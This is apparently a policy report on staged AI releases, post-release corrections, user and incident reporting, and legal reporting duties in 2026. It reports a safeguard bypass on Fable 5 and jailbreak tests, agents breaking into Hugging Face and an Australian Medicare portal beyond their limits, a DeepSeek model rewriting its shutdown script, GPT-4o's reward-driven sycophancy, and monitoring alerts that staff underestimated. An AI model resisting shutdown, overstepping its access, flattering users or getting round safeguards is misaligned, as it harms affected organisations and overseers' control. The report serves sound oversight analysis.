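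The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, many weaker models identified the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. On this evidence, the bypass added almost no risk, although Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion. Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them very strong.

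Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique. The government lifted the order on June 30, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos remains restricted. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted security teams and life scientists can apply through two verification programmes, and by default the company keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

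### The US government's request on GPT-5.6

In late June, the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy and Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners before releasing it more widely. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

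The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. A White House official later said that no permission was "required or granted", and pointed to a June 2 executive order that bars mandatory licensing of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order instead sets up a voluntary framework for companies to give the government up to 30 days of early access. A government request may still be hard to refuse, especially two weeks after a separate government order took Anthropic's newest models offline.

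OpenAI gave combination risk as a reason for a phased release in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which says that benchmark scores can miss some uses of a model, including those in which it is "combined with other tools". The company wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards restrained misuse and still let honest users work efficiently. The partners could connect the model to tools because they used it through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding software. Twenty approved companies could provide good evidence about honest work but very little about misuse, for which OpenAI relied more on outside testers and on 700,000 hours of computing time for automated attacks on its safeguards.

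CAISI also tested the model, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the testing, but not what it or the preview had found. Outsiders therefore couldn't judge whether the results justified wider access or the government merely had no further objections.

### The phased release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI learned the most about GPT-6 Astra before anyone outside the company had general access to it. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted access to tools. By September 1, it had concluded that the model was Critical.

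OpenAI based some of the tests at this stage on the Hugging Face incident, in which agents taking a hacking test attacked another company's systems. It recreated the conditions with decoy targets. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a set of jailbreak attempts related to hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%.

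The first stage of outside access lasted at most five days. On September 3, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, and Axios reported that paying ChatGPT customers and API developers would get it within days. By September 8, the model was rolling out in ChatGPT, according to WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026). Five days may be long enough to notice many false alarms, but not to search carefully for harmful combinations. OpenAI published its main safety results on or before September 3, so they could not include anything the first customers found.

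OpenAI also limited who could use Astra's advanced hacking abilities. It offered them to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. On November 5, it launched GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model for vulnerability research, as Riley reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026). These limits probably reduced risk more than the five-day head start did, because OpenAI intended them to stay in place after the public got the rest of the model.

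### Corrections after release

A developer that hosts its model can correct a problem without shutting down the whole service. The narrowest correction is to close or restrict one user's account. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it flags as high risk. Someone who loses access can still open another account or switch to another company's model.

Removing a tool affects everyone who relies on it, but it breaks a harmful combination only if users cannot connect a substitute. A developer can also block one kind of request. Anthropic's new classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding work. Fable 5 notifies users when the classifier flags a request. Anthropic's biology classifier blocked too much legitimate research, so Anthropic rewrote its rules with advice from experts and retrained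 it to allow more harmless uses.

If an update caused the problem, the developer can restore the earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in 2025. This requires keeping the earlier model ready to run. Restoring it doesn't help if it can take part in the same harmful combination.

The most drastic correction is to withdraw the model altogether. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 pm on June 12 and shut down Fable 5 that evening, which shows how fast a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Customers then went without it for almost three weeks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases.

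Developers and governments therefore need to agree on how serious a fault must be before they withdraw a model. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many harmful tasks they work for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others could find them. Anyone using the scale should judge how much a jailbreak adds when combined with the attacker's other models and tools. Otherwise, a jailbreak that supplies the one missing part of a harmful task could look unimportant.

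Withdrawing access only stops new use. People keep the code and answers they have saved and can still pass them to other models.

### Why nobody can recall open weights

None of these corrections works on a model that people have downloaded. The model runs on their own machines without contacting the developer, so the developer can't close their accounts or block their requests. The developer can publish a safer version and take down the original file, but people who have a copy can keep using and sharing it. A stricter licence for the next version restrains only people who choose to comply with it.

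Users of a downloaded model also lose the safeguards that a hosting company runs around it, and have to add their own if they want to replace them. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI tested a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with the provider's safeguards and 40% of the time without them.

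About a week after those tests, on December 3, DeepSeek published a new risk policy. The company still intends to publish weights, but approving a model for its hosted service will no longer count as approving it for download. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also reported the new restrictions. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. This comparison measures the risk each release adds to what is already available. Because that baseline shifts as new models come out, many small additions can raise the total risk.

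The M4 model from MiniMax, another Chinese developer, could break published cryptographic schemes and combine several software flaws into attacks on the company's own infrastructure. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the general release and will offer them only to selected research institutions in China. The article doesn't explain how MiniMax restricted them. If MiniMax trained the model to refuse, others can remove the refusals. Glukhov and colleagues found that training meant to remove the knowledge isn't reliable either.

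Other delays have been very short. Moonshot launched its Kimi K3 model as a hosted service on July 17, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) gives a mainly commercial explanation for publishing them, which is that other companies could run the model when Moonshot lacked the computing power to meet demand. Ten days of hosting can reveal common faults, but a developer would need to search for harmful combinations during that time and be prepared to cancel the release of the weights.

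The Chinese government may eventually make part of this decision. In July, Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for security and controllability. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government has not yet decided how to balance these goals.

### Objections to restricted access

Restricting access tends to favour organisations that are already powerful. Most of Glasswing's launch partners were large American technology companies, and when the government began to relax its June order, some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first. Access also depends on money. OpenAI gives free ChatGPT users GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in that series, rather than Sol.

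Anthropic can reply that its partners protect many people who will never use Mythos. It estimates that, for most organisations in the programme, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Someone in a country with no Glasswing partner still benefits when a browser company fixes a flaw. This is a good reply for shared software, but the partners' work doesn't help a small company with its own code or a researcher who wants the model for something else.

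Restricted access also leaves out many defenders. OpenAI objected to the GPT-5.6 arrangement as a long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders. According to Anthropic, hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and developers will probably need the most advanced security tools. The roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing after the June expansion were at most about 0.1% of that number. Admitting more might not have made software safer right away, because repairs already lagged behind the discovery of flaws. But Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so its partners' head start would soon end. A restricted release helps defenders most if the developer uses the head start both to help them make repairs and to widen access.

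Whoever grants access also gains power over everyone who asks for it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research. The company dropped the policy on or before June 10, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Two days later, Anthropic was itself subject to a government order that gave no details of the security concern. The company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent and fair process based on technical facts. Anthropic's customers could reasonably ask it for the same, including published criteria, notice when it limits a model, and a way to appeal.

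Keeping a model inside the company creates different risks. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to training systems, private code and security controls, and that staff may use versions without safeguards. Outsiders can rarely examine these arrangements. A model with very few users can therefore be part of a more dangerous combination than one that millions use in a chat window. The Hugging Face incident involved no public user. Fortune reported that an unreleased model, which OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated, played a key role alongside GPT-5.6 Sol.

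Laws in California and New York require frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risk from internal use and to report on it regularly. Delaney and colleagues note that neither law sets a minimum standard for that approach. Toh (2026) also argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky uses out of public view. OpenAI now requires Astra and similar models to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use them, and monitors everything the models do internally. Other developers should also treat internal use as the first stage of a release, with its own tests and limits on tools, even for a model they never intend to sell.

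## Learning of hazards from users after release

Iterative deployment depends on developers learning of problems after release, because a developer can close an account, remove a tool or restore an earlier model only once it knows something is wrong. When a hazard comes from combining several products, whether any developer learns of it may depend on what the person who combined them notices and does.

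### From a user's complaint to a fix

Suppose a bookkeeper's agent runs on one company's model and uses an invoice skill and an email skill by two other authors. The agent emails a customer an invoice that contains another customer's bank details. Each skill works properly by itself, and the fault appears only when the agent uses both in one session. A report of this fault can get lost at any of six steps.

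1. Noticing. The agent works unattended, so the customer may see the extra lines before the bookkeeper does. The customer has no account with any of the three suppliers and may just delete the email.

2. Finding the cause. The bookkeeper may blame a template or her own typing.

3. Sending the report. She has three suppliers to choose from. A feedback button in the chat window reaches the model's developer, but the author of a free skill may have only a page on a code-sharing site.

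4. Reproducing the fault. An engineer needs the versions of the model and both skills, the permissions and the order of the tool calls. The bookkeeper may not know these, and she has good reason not to send logs full of her customers' bank details.

5. Judging how serious it is. One odd invoice looks minor beside thousands of other complaints.

6. Deciding who should fix it. The model's developer can blame the invoice skill for leaving old data where the agent could find it. The skill's author can reply that the model should have known better than to send it.

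If each step succeeded 60% of the time, fewer than 5% of these faults would lead to a fix. The fourth step is probably the easiest to improve. With the user's consent, the agent's software could attach a list of installed components and their versions to every report, leaving out the contents of files and messages.

### Who reports, and what they can see

Developers learn about hazards through several channels besides complaints from users.

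| Channel | Who reports | What they can see | Pay and protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons | Any user | One answer or conversation in one product | No pay, and the company may read the conversation |
| Bug bounties | Security researchers | Faults of the kinds that the company has agreed to pay for | Cash, and permission to test within set rules |
| Flaw reports | Academics, independent testers and other companies | Any products they can obtain, including several together | Usually no pay, and a risk of losing their accounts if a test breaks the terms of service |
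| Incident databases | Journalists, volunteers and the public | Mostly harm that the press has already covered | No pay, and no power to make a company answer |
| The developer's own monitoring | Staff and automated systems | What passes through the developer's service | Salaries, and in some places legal protection for staff who report dangers |

Feedback buttons reach the most people but collect the least information. A developer can learn from a thumbs-down that a user disliked an answer, but not what the user did with it in another program.

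Bounties attract skilled people, but mainly to the kinds of fault a company already suspects. When OpenAI opened its first bounty programme in April 2023, it paid for security flaws in its software and excluded harmful answers from its models. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a model's safeguards on many topics at once. Someone who splits a harmful task between two companies' models may not have broken either company's safeguards, and so may not qualify for a bounty from either. A company could close this gap by also paying testers who complete harmful tasks using its model together with a named open-weight model.

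Outside researchers are best placed to find dangerous combinations of AI capabilities, because they can test rival products together. A single report from them can have a large effect, as the Amazon researchers' findings about Fable 5 did. But many companies' terms of service forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher without explicit permission may lose the account she needs.

Incident databases bring together reports of failures from different companies. Editors of the non-profit AI Incident Database collect reports of harm from the press and the public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a similar monitor based on news articles. Both can reveal patterns that no single developer would see, but usually only after someone has been harmed and a journalist has connected the harm with AI.

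### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' complaints were effective in revealing a hazard in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or overly agreeable. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described widespread reports that the model flattered people and even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

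OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction therefore came about two days after the faulty update was fully released, and the rollback was complete after about four.

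OpenAI had made several checks before the launch:

| Check | What it showed | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests on prepared questions | Generally good results | None of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small share of users | They seemed to like the new version | Approval was a poor guide, since people often like flattery |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off | Sycophancy was not on their list, and OpenAI gave more weight to the good scores |
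| Safety tests that could block a launch | No reason to stop | They dealt mostly with malicious users and a few high-stakes topics |

OpenAI had tested several changes separately, including changes to the model's use of memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they may have caused the sycophancy. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI made all of these changes to its own model and could have tested the whole update for sycophancy before release, but it didn't. Including an outside developer's tool in such a test would have been much harder.

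The episode is mixed evidence for relying on users. Their thumbs-up ratings helped cause the problem, and trial users' approval helped persuade OpenAI to launch. Users' complaints later helped expose the problem, although OpenAI doesn't say how much they contributed compared with its own monitoring. Some of the people most at risk, such as someone whose delusion the model had encouraged, may have been happy with its answers and so not complained.

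This fault was also unusually easy to catch because it appeared in ordinary conversations, anyone could recognise it, and one company controlled the model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even if only one in 10,000 had complained within a week, OpenAI would have received 50,000 complaints.

OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before a launch and to let behavioural faults block it. It also planned an early phase in which volunteers try a model and give direct feedback. It still expects real use to reveal problems that its tests miss, which is reasonable for changes in a model's tone but much less reassuring for a hazard that few users will meet.

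### The chance of receiving one report

Let *p* be the chance that a session shows the hazard, *q* the chance that someone reports it when it does, and *n* the number of sessions. A session produces a report with probability *pq* and no report with probability 1 − *pq*. If sessions are independent, the chance that all *n* of them produce no report is (1 − *pq*)^*n*. The chance of at least one report is therefore

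1 − (1 − *pq*)^*n*.

If a hazard appears in one session in a million, about ten people will encounter it over 10 million sessions. If 1% of those who encounter it report it, the chance of even one report is only about 9.5%. The table compares this hazard with others. All the numbers are invented.

| Hazard | *p* | *q* | Sessions | People who meet it | Chance of a report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
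| A fault that many users see | 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 10 million | 100,000 | over 99.9% |
| A rare accident | 1 in a million | 1% | 10 million | 10 | 9.5% |
| The same accident, with easier reporting | 1 in a million | 10% | 10 million | 10 | 63% |
| The same accident, with more users | 1 in a million | 1% | 100 million | 100 | 63% |
| Misuse that nobody reports | 1 in a million | 0 | 100 million | 100 | 0 |

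Making reports ten times as likely raises the chance of hearing about the accident as much as having ten times as many sessions does. But with more sessions, 100 people encounter the hazard instead of ten. A developer that wants to learn from use should therefore make reporting easier before it seeks more users.

If each person who meets a hazard has a probability *q* of reporting it, an average of 1/*q* people will meet it by the time of the first report, including the person who reports it. When *q* is 1%, that is 100 people, however rare the hazard is. A developer can accept this if the hazard is a badly formatted invoice, but not if each occurrence could kill someone.

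When *q* is zero, *pq* is also zero, and the chance of a report stays at zero however many people use the product.

The formula counts a report as soon as someone sends it, which is optimistic because the developer's staff may not recognise the report as important. If they would recognise only one in ten, the 9.5% falls to about 1%. The formula also treats sessions as independent, but one company may run the same faulty combination thousands of times, so a million sessions may contain far fewer than a million separate chances to notice a problem.

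User reports are still useful despite these figures. Millions of people try combinations that no tester would think of, and listening to them takes a developer little effort. Users are good at finding common, visible faults that harm them or get in their way. If a developer relies on them to find anything else, they become unpaid testers of a risk they may not know about.

### Why misuse produces few reports

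When misuse is deliberate, the person who knows most about it is the one causing the harm. If a fraudster finds that two chatbots together write better scripts than either does alone, he has good reason not to report it. Even an accomplice with second thoughts would have to admit to a crime to come forward.

Victims want the harm to stop, but they may not know that AI was involved. A woman who loses her savings to a man she met online can report him to her bank or the police, but she can't tell whether he wrote the messages himself, had a chatbot write them, or used one company's model for the conversation and another's for the photographs. The police may never contact any AI company, and even if they did, the company would have trouble finding him without an account name or a copy of the chat.

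Prompt injection is a partial exception, because the agent's user is a victim of the outsider who planted the instruction. A user who finds that the agent has sent a file to a stranger has good reason to complain. But the user may not notice, since the attacker will try to make the agent's work look normal.

Each company also sees only its own part of a task that a user splits between two companies' models. One may have a record of harmless technical questions and the other a crude request that its model was too weak to complete, and neither looks important by itself.

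Developers can also monitor for hazards that nobody reports. The same formula applies, with *q* as the chance that the monitor catches a harmful session. Over 10 million sessions, a monitor that caught 20% of the harmful sessions in the rare case would have about an 86% chance of catching at least one. Catching split tasks may be much less likely.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic found misuse

The companies publish threat reports on misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operations fall into seven areas, including hacking, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

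Anthropic says its investigators get their leads from detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. It doesn't list reports from ordinary users, although some may reach the company through the enforcement team. Intelligence partners and open sources matter most for identifying risks from combined capabilities, because they can provide facts about what happened outside Claude.

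All but one of the cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception involved a Fable or Mythos-class model and was a case of distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. This pattern is weak evidence that the newer models are harder to misuse, because Fable 5 was available to the public for only about nine weeks of the period and investigations take time. Anthropic may also have missed the people who were best at hiding.

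The published cases can't show how common misuse is. In an Associated Press article carried by WDBO, Anthropic describes them as the most "notable and novel" activity it has identified, not as typical misuse.

OpenAI has provided some of the clearest evidence that people combine several companies' models. In October 2025, it reported on an influence operation, probably of Russian origin, that had returned after an earlier disruption. The people behind it used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models. OpenAI could recognise the combination because a video prompt is written for use in another model. The maker of the video model would have received only a description of a scene, with nothing to show who wrote it or why.

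Under the same heading, OpenAI listed a group of Chinese-language accounts that sought help with phishing. In February 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese influence operator who also used more than one AI model. It said such people typically combine AI with older tools, such as websites and social media accounts.

These cases probably overrepresent misuse that is easy to detect. The video prompts left a trace of the second model in the first company's logs, but someone who asks only ordinary questions and copies out the answers leaves no such trace. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence operations, which have to reach strangers to succeed and so leave messages, accounts and web pages that an outsider can find. A person who uses two models to learn how to make a weapon may publish nothing until it is too late to prevent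 harm.

A threat report from one company can help another company's investigation, as a report from Anthropic once helped OpenAI. In June 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that it was only one part of the picture. But public reports come out months after much of the activity they describe, and the companies choose what to include.

### Who noticed the agent incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, agents exceeded their limits and entered other organisations' computer systems without being asked to attack those organisations. These were not cases of misuse, but they show how long a serious hazard can go unnoticed or undisclosed.

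| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an organisation's systems | January | Anthropic, in August | September 9 |
| OpenAI agents took over Hugging Face accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site | From May | Outside researchers | September 16 |
| OpenAI agents broke into an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | OpenAI, in mid-August | September 23 |
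| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's own systems | July | Hugging Face, which announced the breach before OpenAI confirmed its part | July 16 |
| Claude models entered three organisations' systems | Before late July | Anthropic, in a review of its logs | July 30 |

OpenAI had early warnings of the Hugging Face breach. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board. About a month later, on June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same activity, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. The monitoring therefore worked, but staff underestimated how serious the alert was. OpenAI took a week to notice the breach and confirmed its part in it on July 21, five days after Hugging Face had announced it.

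The earlier activity on Hugging Face took longer to emerge. According to CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), researchers traced it to May, about four months before the story appeared.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* came out nine days later and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not known about the intrusions until Anthropic told them, so they could not have reported them earlier.

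Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one group of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across that group in August while gathering records for METR, an outside evaluator, and found the January incident in it. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed these and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The UK AI Security Institute separately reported an incident in its own testing of Mythos 5.

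In the Australian case, TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) dates the breach to June 18. OpenAI learned of it about eight weeks later and took nearly four more weeks to notify Medicare, on September 10. The public heard about it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese 13 days after that. Albanese complained that OpenAI's only notice was an email to a generic government inbox (Smalley and Greig, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, 2026).

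OpenAI said it had wanted to give the government a full account, but later accepted that it should have shared its early findings. Anthropic's experience supports sharing early. The company published quickly from an incomplete search and corrected the record six weeks later. In the meantime, the affected organisations could start checking their systems.

A company also has to decide which incidents to disclose. OpenAI judged that a fourth Australian case didn't meet its criterion for disclosure, because the agents' activity seemed consistent with public access to the site. *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (ABC News, 2026) reported a further disclosure on October 2. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models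 took problematic steps, and that many of these cases were not yet public. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the cases are not known to have caused real harm. Publishing every case would make the serious ones hard to find, but at present the company with the most to lose from a disclosure usually decides which cases are serious.

None of these accounts credits an ordinary customer with the discovery, partly because the agents were mostly in internal tests that customers couldn't see.

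### Legal duties to report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

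- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of or tampering with them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model's help with an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

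Members of the public can also report such incidents to the office. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and large developers must give them a way to report anonymously within the company. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised summary of the reports every year, but the individual reports are exempt from public records requests.

The list leaves out most events that would give early warning of combination risk. Because nobody was hurt, the Medicare breach probably wouldn't qualify unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the way the fourth item describes. A split task that a monitor stopped halfway wouldn't qualify either.

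The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

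The code is better suited to combinations because the Act's definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly. The code also asks developers to look beyond their own logs, such as in news reports and incident databases, and to make it easier for users and other companies to report incidents to them. Its category for cybersecurity breaches fits the agent incidents of 2026 better than anything on California's list.

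Both sets of deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. A five-day limit in the Australian case would have brought the notice forward by about three weeks, but OpenAI would still have been unaware of the breach for the first eight weeks. A company that monitors less will have less to report. Deadlines work best when developers are also required to look for incidents, such as by keeping logs and searching them after another company discloses a similar fault.

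The reporting duties also have gaps. Neither law requires the author of a small email skill to report incidents as a frontier developer must, and the developer of an open-weight model may never hear what people did with it.

### Standard flaw reports and sharing between companies

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI, modelled on one that software security researchers have used for decades. Researchers would fill in a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and offer a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A shared coordination centre would send each report to every company the flaw might affect, since a flaw in one model often appears in others.

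With a coordination centre, the bookkeeper could send one report instead of guessing which of three suppliers to tell. The report form would have to ask for every component involved, with its version and permissions. The centre would also need the authority to name one supplier to lead the investigation, or each could keep waiting for the others.

Software security is an imperfect comparison because a software company can usually repair a flaw and then publish the details, while an AI developer may have no complete repair for a misuse that combines individually harmless answers. Sending the method to dozens of companies also gives more people a chance to leak it. The centre could share the full method with only a few investigators and tell the companies which kinds of request to watch for. Misusers could claim to be researchers to gain safe-harbour protection, so that protection should depend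 on registering before the test or reporting the result promptly.

Companies can also share information directly. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such exchanges could reveal combinations that no member would recognise alone. Suppose two companies have the same 100 million users, and each finds 0.1% of them mildly suspicious. Each list would have 100,000 names, too many to investigate. If the suspicions were independent, about 100 people would appear on both lists by chance, so a much larger overlap would be worth examining.

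The two companies' suspicions wouldn't really be independent, because an honest security researcher is likely to look suspicious to both. Matching the lists also means sharing facts about customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The companies could compare scrambled identifiers and reveal only the matches, but they would still need a legal basis, limits on how long they keep the data, and a way for people to challenge a mistaken ban. Someone who misuses both services can avoid a match by using a different name and payment card with each.

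This kind of sharing also works only between companies that have users to compare. When the second model is an open-weight one running on a misuser's own computer, there is no second list of users. The developer of the hosted model then has to rely on the evidence from its own model, or on an outsider, such as a bank, a hospital or the police, who sees the harm and thinks to ask whether AI was involved.
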